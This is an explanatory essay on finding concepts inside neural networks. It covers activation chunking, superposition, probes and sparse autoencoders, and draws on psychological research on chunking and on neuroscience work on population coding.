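# Chunking Theory and the Search for Concepts Inside Neural Networks

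## What it means to find a concept in a neural network

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. Many researchers in the field search for concepts inside the network, meaning patterns in its internal activity that go with things like the word "cheese", plural nouns or French text. They disagree about what sort of pattern to look for. Some study single units, while others study directions in a space of many dimensions. In *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking*, Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) borrowed another candidate from the psychology of memory, where a chunk is a group of items that a person has learned to treat as one. They look for patterns of activity that recur across many units at once.

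### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A neural network is a series of arithmetic operations. Its basic element, the neuron, takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight set during training, and adds up the results. It then usually passes the sum through a simple function such as the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The neuron's output for a given input is its activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the output of the one before. The activations of one layer, listed in a fixed order, form a vector, which represents a point in a space with one dimension per neuron.

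Language models read text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list. The same word can break into different tokens in different places, so when Wu and colleagues study a word like "cheese", they read the network's activity at the word's last token. A hidden state is the network's activation vector at one layer and one position in a sequence.

How many hidden states there are depends on the design. A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and carries a single state forward. The small one that Wu and colleagues trained on strings of letters has 12 hidden units and updates them by the rule

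$$h_n = W\,[x_n;\,h_{n-1}] + b$$

Here $x_n$ is the current letter, coded as a row of zeros with a single one, and $h_{n-1}$ is the previous hidden state. The bracket joins the two end to end, and the network learns $W$ and $b$ during training. Whatever the network retains of earlier letters has to fit into the 12 numbers of the hidden state.

A transformer, the design behind most large language models, keeps a separate vector for every token. Each of its layers has an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a block called an MLP, which works on each position alone. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the vector at a position is a running sum,

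$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

where $a^{(i)}$ is what attention adds at layer $i$ and $m^{(i)}$ is what the MLP adds. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and its vectors are the hidden states that the chunking work records in large models. In LLaMA-3-8B, the model from Meta that serves as its main test case, a hidden state has 4,096 numbers and there are 32 layers. A prompt of 100 tokens therefore produces 3,200 hidden states, or about 13 million numbers. An analyst can read every one of them exactly, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain, and still have no idea what they mean.

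### Why single neurons make poor units

Some neurons stand for a single concept, but others respond to several unrelated things. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that fire for curves at a particular angle and for very little else. They also found a neuron that fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether these had something subtle in common, they generated images that excite the neuron as strongly as possible. The images showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, suggesting that the neuron responds to each of these things separately and not to a shared feature. Language models have such neurons too. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

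Neurons like these are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. An analyst who sees one fire can't tell which concept is present, and the connections between such neurons are even harder to interpret. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible links.

A leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. In this literature, a feature is roughly a property of the input that the network represents, and a feature that a person can name is also called a concept. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) induced superposition in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training a tiny network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When all five were usually present, the network represented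 only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a small example to show why it helps for features to be rare. Three features share a plane, with their directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first is present, with strength $t$, measuring the vector along the three directions gives $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$. A ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero, so the features are recovered exactly, even though there are three of them in two dimensions. If all three are present at equal strength, their directions cancel and the vector is zero, exactly as it would be for an input with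 no features. Superposition relies on such collisions being rare. It works well in large spaces because the number of directions that are almost at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Superposition makes polysemantic neurons unavoidable, but they can arise without it. If two features each lie along their own neuron and both are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, though the feature directions are still at right angles and no information is lost. Bricken and colleagues found a separate cause in the training objective. They imagined a single on-off neuron and four equally likely features, each predicting a different next token. The average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one feature, and falls to about 0.7 if it fires for two. Because the polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss, they gave up on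 designing language models whose neurons each respond to a single feature.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

If concepts lie along directions that cut across neurons, an analyst needs some way of finding the directions. The older of the two established methods, the linear probe, goes back to Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). A probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden state $h$ and predicts a property $y$:

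$$\hat{y} = g(W h + b)$$

The function $g$ turns the raw score into a prediction, for instance a probability between 0 and 1. To fit $W$ and $b$, the analyst needs labelled examples, which are hidden states already marked as having the property or not. A probe for "cheese" would need some hidden states marked "cheese" and others marked "something else". Training changes only the probe and leaves the network under study as it is. The analyst has to supply the property, so this method can find only concepts the analyst has already thought of. Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) treats this limit as inherent to the method.

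A high probe score shows that the information can be read out, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that this alone does not show that the model depends on it. A low score is weaker evidence than it seems that the information is absent. Shi and colleagues give the example of two yes-or-no features packed into one number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. A ReLU reader recovers both features unless they occur together, so it becomes nearly perfect as they get rarer, but the best linear reader never accounts for more than half the variance of either.

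The other method, the sparse autoencoder, needs no labels. It is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list. In the version of Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, an activation vector $x$ goes through two steps,

$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = M^{T}c = \sum_i c_i f_i$$

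and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha \|c\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and its rebuilt copy. The second is the sum of the coefficients $c_i$, which pushes most of them to zero. The number $\alpha$ sets how much accuracy to give up for sparsity. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes a common later variant that drops the second term and keeps only the $K$ largest coefficients. The rows $f_i$ of the matrix $M$ are the dictionary. Each row is a direction in activation space, and researchers hope that each matches one concept.

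Because superposition implies more features than neurons, the dictionary usually has more directions than the layer has neurons. Bricken and colleagues studied a layer of 512 neurons, training on 8 billion activation vectors. They focused on a dictionary of 4,096 directions, though they also tried one of 131,072. The analyst chooses the number of directions, so it doesn't measure how many concepts the network has. After training, a person or another language model reads the passages where a direction's coefficient is high and describes what they share. Peng and colleagues note that concepts are the input to a probe but the output of a sparse autoencoder.

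Two results from 2026 raise the question of whether a learned dictionary is necessary. Arora and colleagues looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject. With the other MLP neurons held at their average values, about 200 were enough to reproduce almost all of the model's preference for the right verb, an account as compact as the one sparse autoencoders gave. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, studied transcoders, close relatives of the sparse autoencoder that imitate what an MLP block does to its input. In late layers, over half of the transcoder activity came from features that each copied a single neuron. Their account of polysemanticity is also more favorable to neurons than the older one. At its highest activations, a neuron tends to represent a single meaning about as cleanly as a learned feature does, and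 the unrelated meanings appear when it is only moderately active. Neurons did badly on very specific concepts, though. For particular two-word phrases, the best dictionary feature's strongest example contained the phrase 76% of the time, while the best neuron's almost never did.

These findings support the use of MLP neurons, but the chunking work on large models examines coordinates of the residual stream. Each MLP neuron has its own nonlinear function applied to it, which encourages features to line up with neurons. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis, and they usually reserve the word "neuron" for units in such a basis. The residual stream has no such function. In principle, one could apply any invertible linear map to its coordinates, undo the map in the weights that follow, and get the same model with quite different coordinate values. Wu and colleagues nevertheless call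 each of the 4,096 coordinates a neuron. This usage is common and harmless, but the recent evidence in favor of MLP neurons doesn't support a method that selects some of these coordinates and leaves out others. When Arora and colleagues described the same MLP blocks by their outputs, which feed the residual stream, they needed about 100 times as many units as when they used MLP neurons.

### Changing an activation and watching the output

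To test whether a network uses a concept, researchers change an activation while the network is running, let the later layers compute from the altered value, and compare the output with what it would have been without the change. Intervention of this kind is needed because neither a probe's accuracy nor a tidy dictionary shows that the network uses the concept.

Cunningham and colleagues found a dictionary direction that is active on apostrophes. When they subtracted its contribution from the residual stream, the score for "s" as the next token fell the most, as one would expect if the model uses the direction to complete words like "let's". In another experiment, the model had to supply "Bob" at the end of a sentence in which Alice and Bob go to the store and Alice gives a snack to someone. The researchers also ran the model on a version with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob", copied some of the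 dictionary coefficients from that run into the original run, and measured how far the predictions moved towards those of the Vanessa version. Copying relatively few coefficients produced most of the shift.

The simplest replacement value for an activation is zero, but the network may hardly ever produce zero in that spot. A strange output may then be due to the unusual input to the next layer. Partly for this reason, Arora and colleagues use the average over a dataset for their main tests.

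### The chunking proposal

Wu's group first set out its idea in *Discovering Chunks in Neural Embeddings for Interpretability* in February 2025. A fuller paper, *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking*, followed in May and appeared at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine-learning conference. The group reasons that people cope with large amounts of sensory input by picking out pieces that recur. A network trained on text or other natural data faces the same regularities, so its activity ought to mirror them, and an analyst should be able to divide that activity into recurring pieces too. Such a piece, called an activation chunk, is a pattern over some or all of the neurons in a layer. Formally, it is the region containing all hidden states whose values on the chosen neurons lie within a set distance of an average. The group offers three ways to find chunks, one for small networks, one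 for concepts that come with labels and one for when there are no labels.

When reading the results, it helps to separate whether a unit recurs, whether it detects the concept, and whether the network uses it. Establishing one of these settles little about the others. For example, a state that appears at the start of every text recurs reliably but doesn't help find "cheese". To detect a concept, a pattern must appear when the concept does and be absent when it doesn't, and a method can do well on the first condition while failing the second.

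Showing that a network uses a feature is harder still. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels. A claim at the lowest level is only that some decoder can extract information about the feature from the hidden state. The fifth level requires an intervention that shifts behaviour through the claimed pathway, and the sixth requires an account that predicts the effects of changes it wasn't fitted to. One case they report shows how far apart the levels can be. A sparse autoencoder had 593 dictionary entries in the neighbourhood of a single direction, because activations varied so much along it. But when researchers replaced the activity along that direction with values from other inputs, at every position after the first token, the model's output barely changed.

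## What a chunk is in psychology

Treating a group of items as one leaves a person with fewer things to remember. Gilchrist's *How should we measure chunks?* (2015) gives the example of the letter string AWOLNASAMIA. Someone who knows the abbreviations AWOL, NASA and MIA has three things to remember, while someone who doesn't has eleven.

*What's in a Name?* (Gobet, Lloyd-Kelly and Lane, 2016) adopts a definition of a chunk as a set of elements that are strongly associated with one another and weakly associated with the elements of other chunks. It distinguishes two processes called chunking. Deliberate chunking is a conscious strategy, such as remembering the digits 1939 as the year the Second World War began. Automatic chunking happens unintentionally as people become familiar with a subject, and it leaves a lasting trace in long-term memory. People can usually say what their deliberate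 chunks are, but psychologists have to infer the automatic ones from behaviour. Most of the research below is about how to do that.

### Memory span

In *The Magical Number Seven*, Miller (1956) used "chunks" to mean the items people hold in immediate memory, which psychologists test by reading out a list and asking people to repeat it. The information in a list can be measured in bits, where one bit settles one yes-or-no question. A binary digit carries 1 bit, a decimal digit about 3.3, and a word drawn at random from a set of 1,000 about 10. People can repeat about nine binary digits (9 bits), seven decimal digits (23 bits), or five words (50 bits). If memory held a fixed number of bits, these totals would be roughly equal. The limit seems to apply to the number of chunks, almost regardless of how much information each contains.

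If that is right, people should be able to remember more by packing more into each chunk. The psychologist Sidney Smith tested this on himself by learning to rename groups of binary digits. In groups of three, the string 101000100111001110 splits into 101, 000, 100, 111, 001 and 110, which become 5, 0, 4, 7, 1 and 6. Smith could remember 12 of these renamed digits, so he should have been able to repeat 36 binary digits, and he roughly did. With groups of four or five, he reached about 40. Volunteers who had studied the codes for only five or ten minutes improved less than this calculation predicted. Miller inferred that the translation has to be almost automatic, or the listener loses the next group while working on the last one.

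Miller admitted that "we are not very definite about what constitutes a chunk of information". Five short words are also about 15 speech sounds, and counting them as five chunks merely because five fits the limit would be circular. To test the idea, researchers needed a way to tell where one chunk ends and the next begins without relying on memory span.

### Chess positions and the two-second pause

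*Thought and Choice in Chess* (de Groot, 1978) describes a 1944 experiment in which four chess players saw positions from obscure master games, mostly for two to ten seconds, and then reconstructed them from memory. Over 14 positions, the former world champion Max Euwe and de Groot, who considered himself a weak master, each earned 93% of the available points. A city champion earned 68% and a weaker club player 51%, even though both sometimes had slightly longer to look. The masters' commentaries suggested that they saw the board in large complexes, such as a castled king with the pawns around it. They also filled gaps by reasoning. Euwe placed one knight partly because he remembered that the king was completely closed in, so something had to be on that square.

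Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, tested whether chess masters simply have better memories by showing a master, a strong club player and a beginner both real middle-game positions and boards with the pieces scattered at random. After five seconds with a real position of 24 to 26 pieces, the master put about 16 pieces back correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. With random boards, all three did worse than the beginner had done with real positions, and the master had no advantage.

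Stronger players recall random boards slightly better than weaker ones, although textbooks went on to repeat that expertise makes no difference there. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, compared 13 experiments and found that the strongest players beat the weakest on random boards in 12 of them. The exception was the 1973 study, in which the master recalled an average of two pieces and the beginner three. The advantage is usually about one piece for every 400 rating points, compared with about five on real positions. Chunking can explain it, because a random board will occasionally contain a familiar pattern and masters know more patterns.

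To find the boundaries between chunks, Chase and Simon also filmed the players copying positions that stayed in view. They assumed that a player takes in one chunk per glance. The interval between two pieces seldom exceeded two seconds when players placed them without looking back, and averaged about three seconds when they looked back in between. Players could not look back in the memory task, so Chase and Simon treated any pause of more than two seconds as a boundary.

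To check this rule, they recorded whether one piece in each consecutive pair attacked or defended the other, whether the two stood on adjacent squares, and whether they shared a colour or type. In the memory task, the mix of relations between pieces placed a short pause apart correlated at 0.89 with the mix within a single glance in the copying task, and at about zero with the mix expected from random pairs. For pieces placed a long pause apart, the correlation with random pairs was 0.87, so these pieces were related little more than any two pieces on the board.

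By this measure, the master's first chunk in a middle-game position averaged 3.8 pieces, compared with 2.6 for the club player and 2.4 for the beginner. Most of the master's chunks were stock formations such as pawn chains. The master also recalled more chunks, 7.7 per position against 5.7 and 5.3. This was hard to explain if everyone's short-term memory holds about the same number of chunks, as the theory assumes, because skill should then affect only chunk size.

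Gobet and Simon (1998), in *Expert Chess Memory*, repeated the study with 26 players. They used a computer display in case the number of pieces a hand can hold had limited chunk size. After they subtracted the time taken to move the mouse, 79.5% of the intervals within a glance were under two seconds, compared with 1.1% of the intervals between glances. The masters' largest chunks averaged about 17 pieces, and their recall exceeded the weakest group's by less than one chunk. These results remove most of the difficulty, although a unit of 17 pieces is more like a whole type of position than a cluster. Gobet and Simon call such units templates, which have a fixed core and slots for details that vary.

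Another definition ignores timing and assigns consecutive pieces to the same chunk if they share at least two relations. When players recalled real positions, the two definitions agreed on 74% of placements. This is good evidence that both reflect something in the player's memory, but for about a quarter of placements, whether a piece belongs to the same chunk as the previous one depends on which definition the researcher uses.

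### How people learn chunks

Two families of computer model describe how chess players and other experts might acquire their chunks. EPAM, which Feigenbaum and Simon developed, and its descendant CHREST represent long-term memory as a branching network. A pattern enters at the top, and tests on its features sort it down to a node. In CHREST, as Gobet and colleagues explain, each node is a chunk, and the network grows by discrimination and familiarisation. Discrimination adds a new branch and node when a pattern conflicts with what its node contains. Familiarisation adds detail to a node that is correct but incomplete. Short-term memory needs to hold only a pointer to the node.

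In these models, chunks are slow to learn but quick to use. Gobet and Simon estimated that learning a chunk takes five to ten seconds, and an earlier simulation had suggested that a chess expert needs between 10,000 and 100,000 chunks. Chunks can also contain other chunks. *Chunks, Schemata, and Retrieval Structures* (Gobet, Lane and Lloyd-Kelly, 2015) describes a version of EPAM that simulated a person who had trained himself to repeat up to 106 digits. It grouped the digits into familiar items such as running times, those items into larger groups, and those groups into clusters.

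Infants face a similar problem when they listen to speech, because speakers don't reliably pause between words. In *Statistical Learning by 8-Month-Old Infants*, Saffran, Aslin and Newport (1996) played babies two minutes of synthetic speech made of four nonsense words, such as "bidaku" and "padoti", in random order and without pauses. Within a word, the same syllable always came next, so "da" always followed "bi". After a word ended, any of the other three words could follow, so each possible next syllable had a one in three chance. The babies then listened longer to sequences that straddled a word boundary than to the words, as infants often do with things they find less familiar, so they had learned something about the words from the order of the syllables alone.

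Perruchet and Vinter's PARSER model shows how a learner could do this without calculating any probabilities. *Chunking as a rational solution to the speed–accuracy trade-off* (Wu, Éltető and colleagues, 2023) describes how PARSER cuts the incoming syllables into pieces of random size and gives each piece a weight, which rises whenever the piece recurs and otherwise decays. Suppose it cuts out "bida" and "kupa". "Bida" recurs every time someone says "bidaku", but "kupa" recurs only when "bidaku" is immediately followed by "padoti", which is about a third as often. Fragments that cross word boundaries therefore tend to fade, while fragments of words survive and combine into whole words.

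### Stored units or transition probabilities

The babies' behaviour doesn't show whether they had stored "bidaku" as a unit or learned only how likely each syllable is to follow another. In the second case, the sequences that straddled two words would have seemed odd because they contain an unlikely transition between syllables. A simple recurrent network of the kind Jeffrey Elman introduced can learn such expectations just by predicting the next item, without a list of words. Pauses don't distinguish the two possibilities either, because a learner that knew only the probabilities would also slow down where the next item is hard to predict.

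Researchers who favour chunks point to cases where people know the whole better than its parts. Giroux and Rey (2009), in *Lexical and Sublexical Units in Speech Perception*, had adults listen to an artificial language for either two or ten minutes. After ten minutes, but not after two, they recognised whole words better than fragments of those words. This is hard to explain if people learn only the links between a word's parts, because anyone who knows all the links in a word also knows those in its fragments. The PARSER model predicts this result because it stops strengthening the fragments once it processes the word as a unit.

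The best evidence against the view that learners store words as units comes from *The Surprising Power of Statistical Learning* (Endress and Mehler, 2009). Adults listened to an artificial language in which certain "phantom words" never occurred, although the syllable transitions inside them were as probable as those inside real words. After hearing the real words 600 times, the adults found them no more familiar than the phantoms. A learner who had stored the real words as units should have been able to tell the two apart. People did recognise the real words when the stream included slight speech-like cues.

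Neither result rules out the other kind of knowledge. People seem able to learn both, and the length of exposure and the cues in the signal affect which one shows up in a test. The model that leads to the neural-network work stores both.

### The hierarchical chunking model on a short string

Wu, Éltető, Dasgupta and Schulz presented the hierarchical chunking model at NeurIPS in 2022. A later paper from the group, *Two types of motifs enhance human recall and generalization of long sequences*, describes its main loop. The model starts with single items as its only chunks. It counts how often each chunk occurs and how often each one follows another. If two neighbouring chunks occur together more often than expected from their separate frequencies, it joins them into a new chunk and stores it. It then reads the sequence using the largest stored chunk that fits at each point and continues counting,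 now including the new chunks.

Suppose the model is given the 20-letter string ABCDABCABDDABCDABABC and, for simplicity, rereads the whole string after every merger. A and B each occur six times, and C and D four times each. If the letters were in random order, A followed by B would occur about 0.3 × 0.3 × 19 = 1.7 times among the 19 neighbouring pairs. It occurs six times, more than any other pair, so the model joins the two letters.

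| Chunks in memory | How the model reads the string | Units | Leading pair | Count | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | A B C D A B C A B D D A B C D A B A B C | 20 | A, then B | 6 | 1.7 |
| the same and AB | AB C D AB C AB D D AB C D AB AB C | 14 | AB, then C | 4 | 1.6 |
| the same and ABC | ABC D ABC AB D D ABC D AB ABC | 10 | ABC, then D | 2 | 1.4 |

On the second reading, AB is followed by C four times, and C never follows anything else, so the model forms ABC. On the third, the leading pair is tied with another and occurs only twice, where chance would give 1.4. With so little data, that difference isn't evidence of a real connection, so the merging stops. The string has shrunk from 20 units to ten. AB still appears on its own in two places, although it is also part of ABC. The model still counts what follows what, but the counts now describe transitions between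 chunks, and it treats the next letter within a chunk as certain.

Text compression and the programs that divide text into tokens for language models work in much the same way. Wu and colleagues later used this kind of merging in discrete sequence chunking, their method for small neural networks, which merges coded hidden states instead of letters.

### Giving up accuracy for speed

In a 2023 study, Wu and colleagues asked when it is worth the risk to treat an uncertain next item as certain. Participants pressed one of four keys as prompts appeared on a screen, in ten blocks of 100 trials. In the first two blocks and the last two, the prompts followed fixed probabilities. If the keys are labelled A, B, C and D, B followed A and D followed C with probability 0.9, while C followed B and A followed D with probability 0.7. The six blocks in between were for training, and changes in behaviour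 from the first blocks to the last showed what people had learned from them.

Their model treats each response as a race between four counters, one per key. A counter starts at the logarithm of the probability the model gives that key and climbs until it reaches 1. The counter for the prompted key climbs at an average rate of 0.5 and the others at about 0.17. Suppose B has just appeared and C comes next, as it usually does. If the model gives C its true probability of 0.7, C's counter takes about 2.7 units of time to reach 1. If the model has stored BC as a chunk, the counter starts at zero and takes only 2.

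Now suppose D appears instead, and the three less likely keys have a probability of 0.1 each. Without the chunk, D's counter finishes after about 6.6 units, while C's would need 8.1, so the model presses the right key. With the chunk, D's starting probability is only 0.01. C's counter finishes after 6 units, while D's would need 11.2, so the model presses the wrong key.

In the first experiment, the training sequences contained either no chunks, the chunk AB or the chunk ABC, and participants chunked more when there were chunks to find. In the second, no training sequence contained true chunks. The prompts followed the same probabilities throughout, but the researchers told one group to be fast and the other to be accurate. The fast group formed more and longer chunks and made more mistakes, while the accurate group learned the actual probabilities better. The model behaved similarly in simulations.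 It recovered the true probabilities when optimized only for accuracy, but treated both the 0.9 and the 0.7 transitions as certain when optimized only for speed.

These results make the dispute over chunks and probabilities seem less likely to have a single answer, since the same statistics led to different knowledge under different instructions. They also show that one can't infer a learner's chunks from the data alone, because the fast group formed units that were not part of the process that generated the sequence.

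### The learner's unit and the analyst's unit

In all this research, a chunk is a group of items that the learner treats as one unit. A pawn chain is a chunk for a chess master because the master takes it in, stores it and puts it back on the board as one thing, while a beginner may have to remember each pawn separately. Psychologists infer this from behavior, such as where players pause as they replace the pieces and how much worse they recall pieces placed at random.

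An activation chunk is a regularity identified from outside the network. The researcher, or an algorithm the researcher runs, does the grouping, and the network may never process the result as a unit. Psychologists also make arbitrary choices, such as the two-second rule. But a pause is a sign of grouping in the learner's own behaviour, whereas similarity between two hidden states is the analyst's measurement.

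The idea of a chunk borrowed from psychology keeps recurrence as its central requirement. Only discrete sequence chunking also keeps hierarchy, by merging strings of states into longer strings. The other two extraction methods, population averaging and unsupervised chunk discovery, process one hidden state at a time and don't build large chunks out of small ones.

An activation chunk requires much less cohesion than a psychological chunk. The parts of a psychological chunk are more strongly tied to one another than to anything outside it, and recalling one part brings back the rest within a couple of seconds. The neurons in an activation chunk only have to stay close to an average. They don't have to be more strongly tied to one another than to the rest of the layer, and setting half of them to their usual values doesn't have to move the other half to theirs.

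Reuse is no longer part of the definition either. A chess player can recognise a familiar formation in a game that nobody has played before. In a neural network, an analyst can copy an activation chunk into a new context and observe the effect, but showing that the network itself reuses the pattern as a unit requires separate evidence.

Miller needed chunks to explain how people get around a memory that holds only a handful of items. A layer of a language model passes on its whole hidden state at every position, so it has no comparable need to pack that state into a few units. Activation chunks are meant to help the person studying the network, whose own capacity is limited.

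## Population coding and how it entered interpretability

The idea of a recurring unit comes from psychology, which offers little guidance on where in a network to look for one. Looking across many neurons at once is an idea from neuroscience, where researchers have long disagreed about whether the brain represents a thing by the activity of one neuron or of many together. The second possibility is called population coding.

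### Grandmother cells and concept cells

The extreme form of single-neuron coding is the grandmother cell, a neuron that responds only to one's grandmother. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* traces the idea to the 1960s, when Lettvin proposed such cells and Konorski independently proposed similar "gnostic" ones. A brain that worked entirely this way would need a dedicated cell for everything a person could recognise, and the death of one cell could leave them unable to recognise their grandmother.

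Testing the idea in people requires recordings from single human neurons. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) describes how researchers get them. Surgeons implant electrodes in some people whose epilepsy resists drugs, to find out where the seizures start, and fine wires at the tips also pick up individual neurons. The patients look at about 100 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and relatives, six times each. The researchers then select the pictures that made a neuron respond and show those many more times. In one such session with 12 pictures, a neuron in the hippocampus produced 45% of its spikes, or electrical pulses, on the trials with Stonehenge. A neuron that responded equally to all 12 would have produced about 8%. Other neurons respond to different photographs of one person, and also to that person's written or spoken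 name. Researchers call them concept cells.

Concept cells are less exclusive than the grandmother story requires. The best-known one responded to pictures of Jennifer Aniston, but also to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. Rey and colleagues recorded one that responded to Prince William, to Kate Middleton and to the two together. A concept is also unlikely to have only one cell. Each bundle has only eight recording wires, so researchers would almost never find the neuron for Stonehenge if the brain had only one.

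According to Barwich's *The Value of Failure in Science*, Quian Quiroga, whose team discovered concept cells, doesn't regard them as grandmother cells in the original sense. A commentary on *The Value of Failure in Science* replies that concept cells and grandmother cells are the same, because a neuron whose activity means something on its own can't belong to a population code. This argument works only if population coding is defined to exclude neurons that are informative on their own. A few thousand neurons could each respond mostly to Stonehenge and still represent it jointly. Barlow suggested something similar in 1972, attributing perception to "a rather small number of neurons selected from a very large population" of mostly silent cells (quoted in *High-Dimensional Brain in a High-Dimensional World*). Neuroscientists call this a sparse code.

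### The population vector

The standard example of population coding comes from Georgopoulos's work in the 1980s on the motor cortex of monkeys. Each neuron there fires fastest when the arm moves in one direction, its preferred direction, and more slowly the further the movement departs from it. As *Toward Reflective Spiking Neural Networks Exploiting Memristive Devices* explains, one has to pool many such neurons to compute which way the monkey is about to move. In a simple version, a neuron with preferred direction $\theta_i$ responds to a movement in direction $\theta$ at the rate

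$$r_i = b + k\cos(\theta - \theta_i)$$

and the population vector is the sum of all the preferred directions, each weighted by its neuron's rate:

$$P = \sum_i r_i\,u_i$$

Here $u_i$ is an arrow of length one pointing in the direction $\theta_i$.

Suppose four neurons prefer right, up, left and down, with $b = 30$ and $k = 20$ spikes per second, and the arm moves 30 degrees above rightward. The neurons fire at 47.3, 40, 12.7 and 20 spikes per second. The rightward part of the sum is 47.3 − 12.7 = 34.6 and the upward part is 40 − 20 = 20, which gives an arrow at 30 degrees. The firing rate of the "up" neuron alone isn't enough to determine the direction, because it is also 40 when the arm moves at 150 degrees.

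If the "right" neuron happens to fire eight extra spikes, the estimate shifts to about 25 degrees. With hundreds of neurons, such errors mostly cancel if they are independent, but adding more neurons doesn't remove errors that many of them share.

### Averaging over trials

A neuron's response also varies from one repetition to the next, even when the stimulus or movement is the same. Researchers usually repeat the trial many times and average the responses. If each response is a fixed signal plus independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the error of an average over $n$ trials has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. For example, averaging nine trials reduces a standard deviation of six spikes to two.

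This works only if the signal is fixed. In *Neural population dynamics during reaching* (2012), Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues recorded from monkeys' motor cortex for an average of 810 trials per neuron, spread over at least 27 kinds of reach. To keep the signal fixed, they trained the monkeys to repeat each reach in almost exactly the same way and discarded the few trials in which the movement differed.

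An average can hide changes in a signal. Rey and colleagues showed patients the same pictures 20 to 30 times and found that concept cells' responses weakened over roughly the first 15 presentations, then levelled off above baseline. The average over the whole session is a single intermediate value that doesn't show this decline. Averaging across contexts can also mislead, because a neuron that fires at 30 spikes per second in one task and 10 in another has an average of 20, which was not its rate in either task.

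### Trajectories and manifolds

The firing rates of 100 neurons at one moment define a point in a 100-dimensional space, just as a network's hidden state does. Over time the point traces a path, which neuroscientists call a neural trajectory. These paths often stay close to a surface, called a neural manifold, that has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons.

Churchland and colleagues used trajectories to compare two accounts of motor cortex. In the traditional account, each neuron's rate is a function of features of the movement, such as the velocity of the hand. In the other, the population is a dynamical system, whose present state largely determines what it does next:

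$$\dot r(t) = f(r(t)) + u(t)$$

Here $r$ lists the rates of all the neurons, $\dot r$ is how fast they are changing, and $u$ is input from outside. The team reduced the recordings to the six dimensions with the most variation and fitted a version of this equation that allows only rotation. In a plane, it says that

$$\dot x_1 = -\omega x_2, \qquad \dot x_2 = \omega x_1$$

A state at (1, 0) moves towards (0, 1) and then towards (−1, 0), so it moves in a circle at a speed set by $\omega$.

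During the first 200 milliseconds of movement-related activity, the population state rotated the same way for every kind of reach, even when the arm moved in opposite directions. The plane with the strongest rotation accounted for an average of 28% of the variation in the data. Neither simulated neurons tuned to hand velocity nor recordings from the monkeys' muscles showed consistent rotation. Faster reaches had larger rotations, but the state did not complete them more quickly. The rotations also helped explain why single neurons had looked disorderly. A neuron's preferred direction while the monkey prepared to move barely predicted its preferred direction during the movement, but a mix of a few rotating patterns could produce both.

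Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings of rotation dynamics*, found a more mundane explanation. They reanalysed some of the same data and saw that the neurons peaked in roughly the same order whatever the reach. They then simulated neurons with no tuning to movement, each producing a bump of activity of random height one millisecond after the neuron before it. The analysis returned circles once the starting time also varied between conditions, but not when all the neurons peaked together.

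The simulation shows how little it takes to produce rotations, though the rotations in the cortex are still real. Later work complicates the original account further. *Neural population dynamics in motor cortex are different for reach and grasp* reports weak or absent rotations during grasping. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* also reports them in somatosensory cortex, which processes touch and body position, so they aren't unique to areas that issue movement commands. Activation chunks face the same difficulty, since a population pattern can recur reliably and still be compatible with several quite different mechanisms.

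### Circuits or populations

In *Towards the neural population doctrine* (2019), Saxena and Cunningham argued that neuroscientists increasingly see populations of neurons as the brain's essential unit of computation. They drew on four areas of research, including artificial neural networks, so ideas were already moving between neuroscience and neural network research. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) links the popularity of the population view to devices that record many single neurons at once.

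A related debate is over how to explain cognition. The Sherringtonian view, named after Charles Sherrington, who studied reflexes, explains cognition by specific neurons and the connections between them. The Hopfieldian view, named after John Hopfield, who studied distributed networks, explains it by the spaces that population activity moves through, and treats the connections as a further detail. Both sides accept that neurons and populations matter, but they disagree about which should come first in the explanation.

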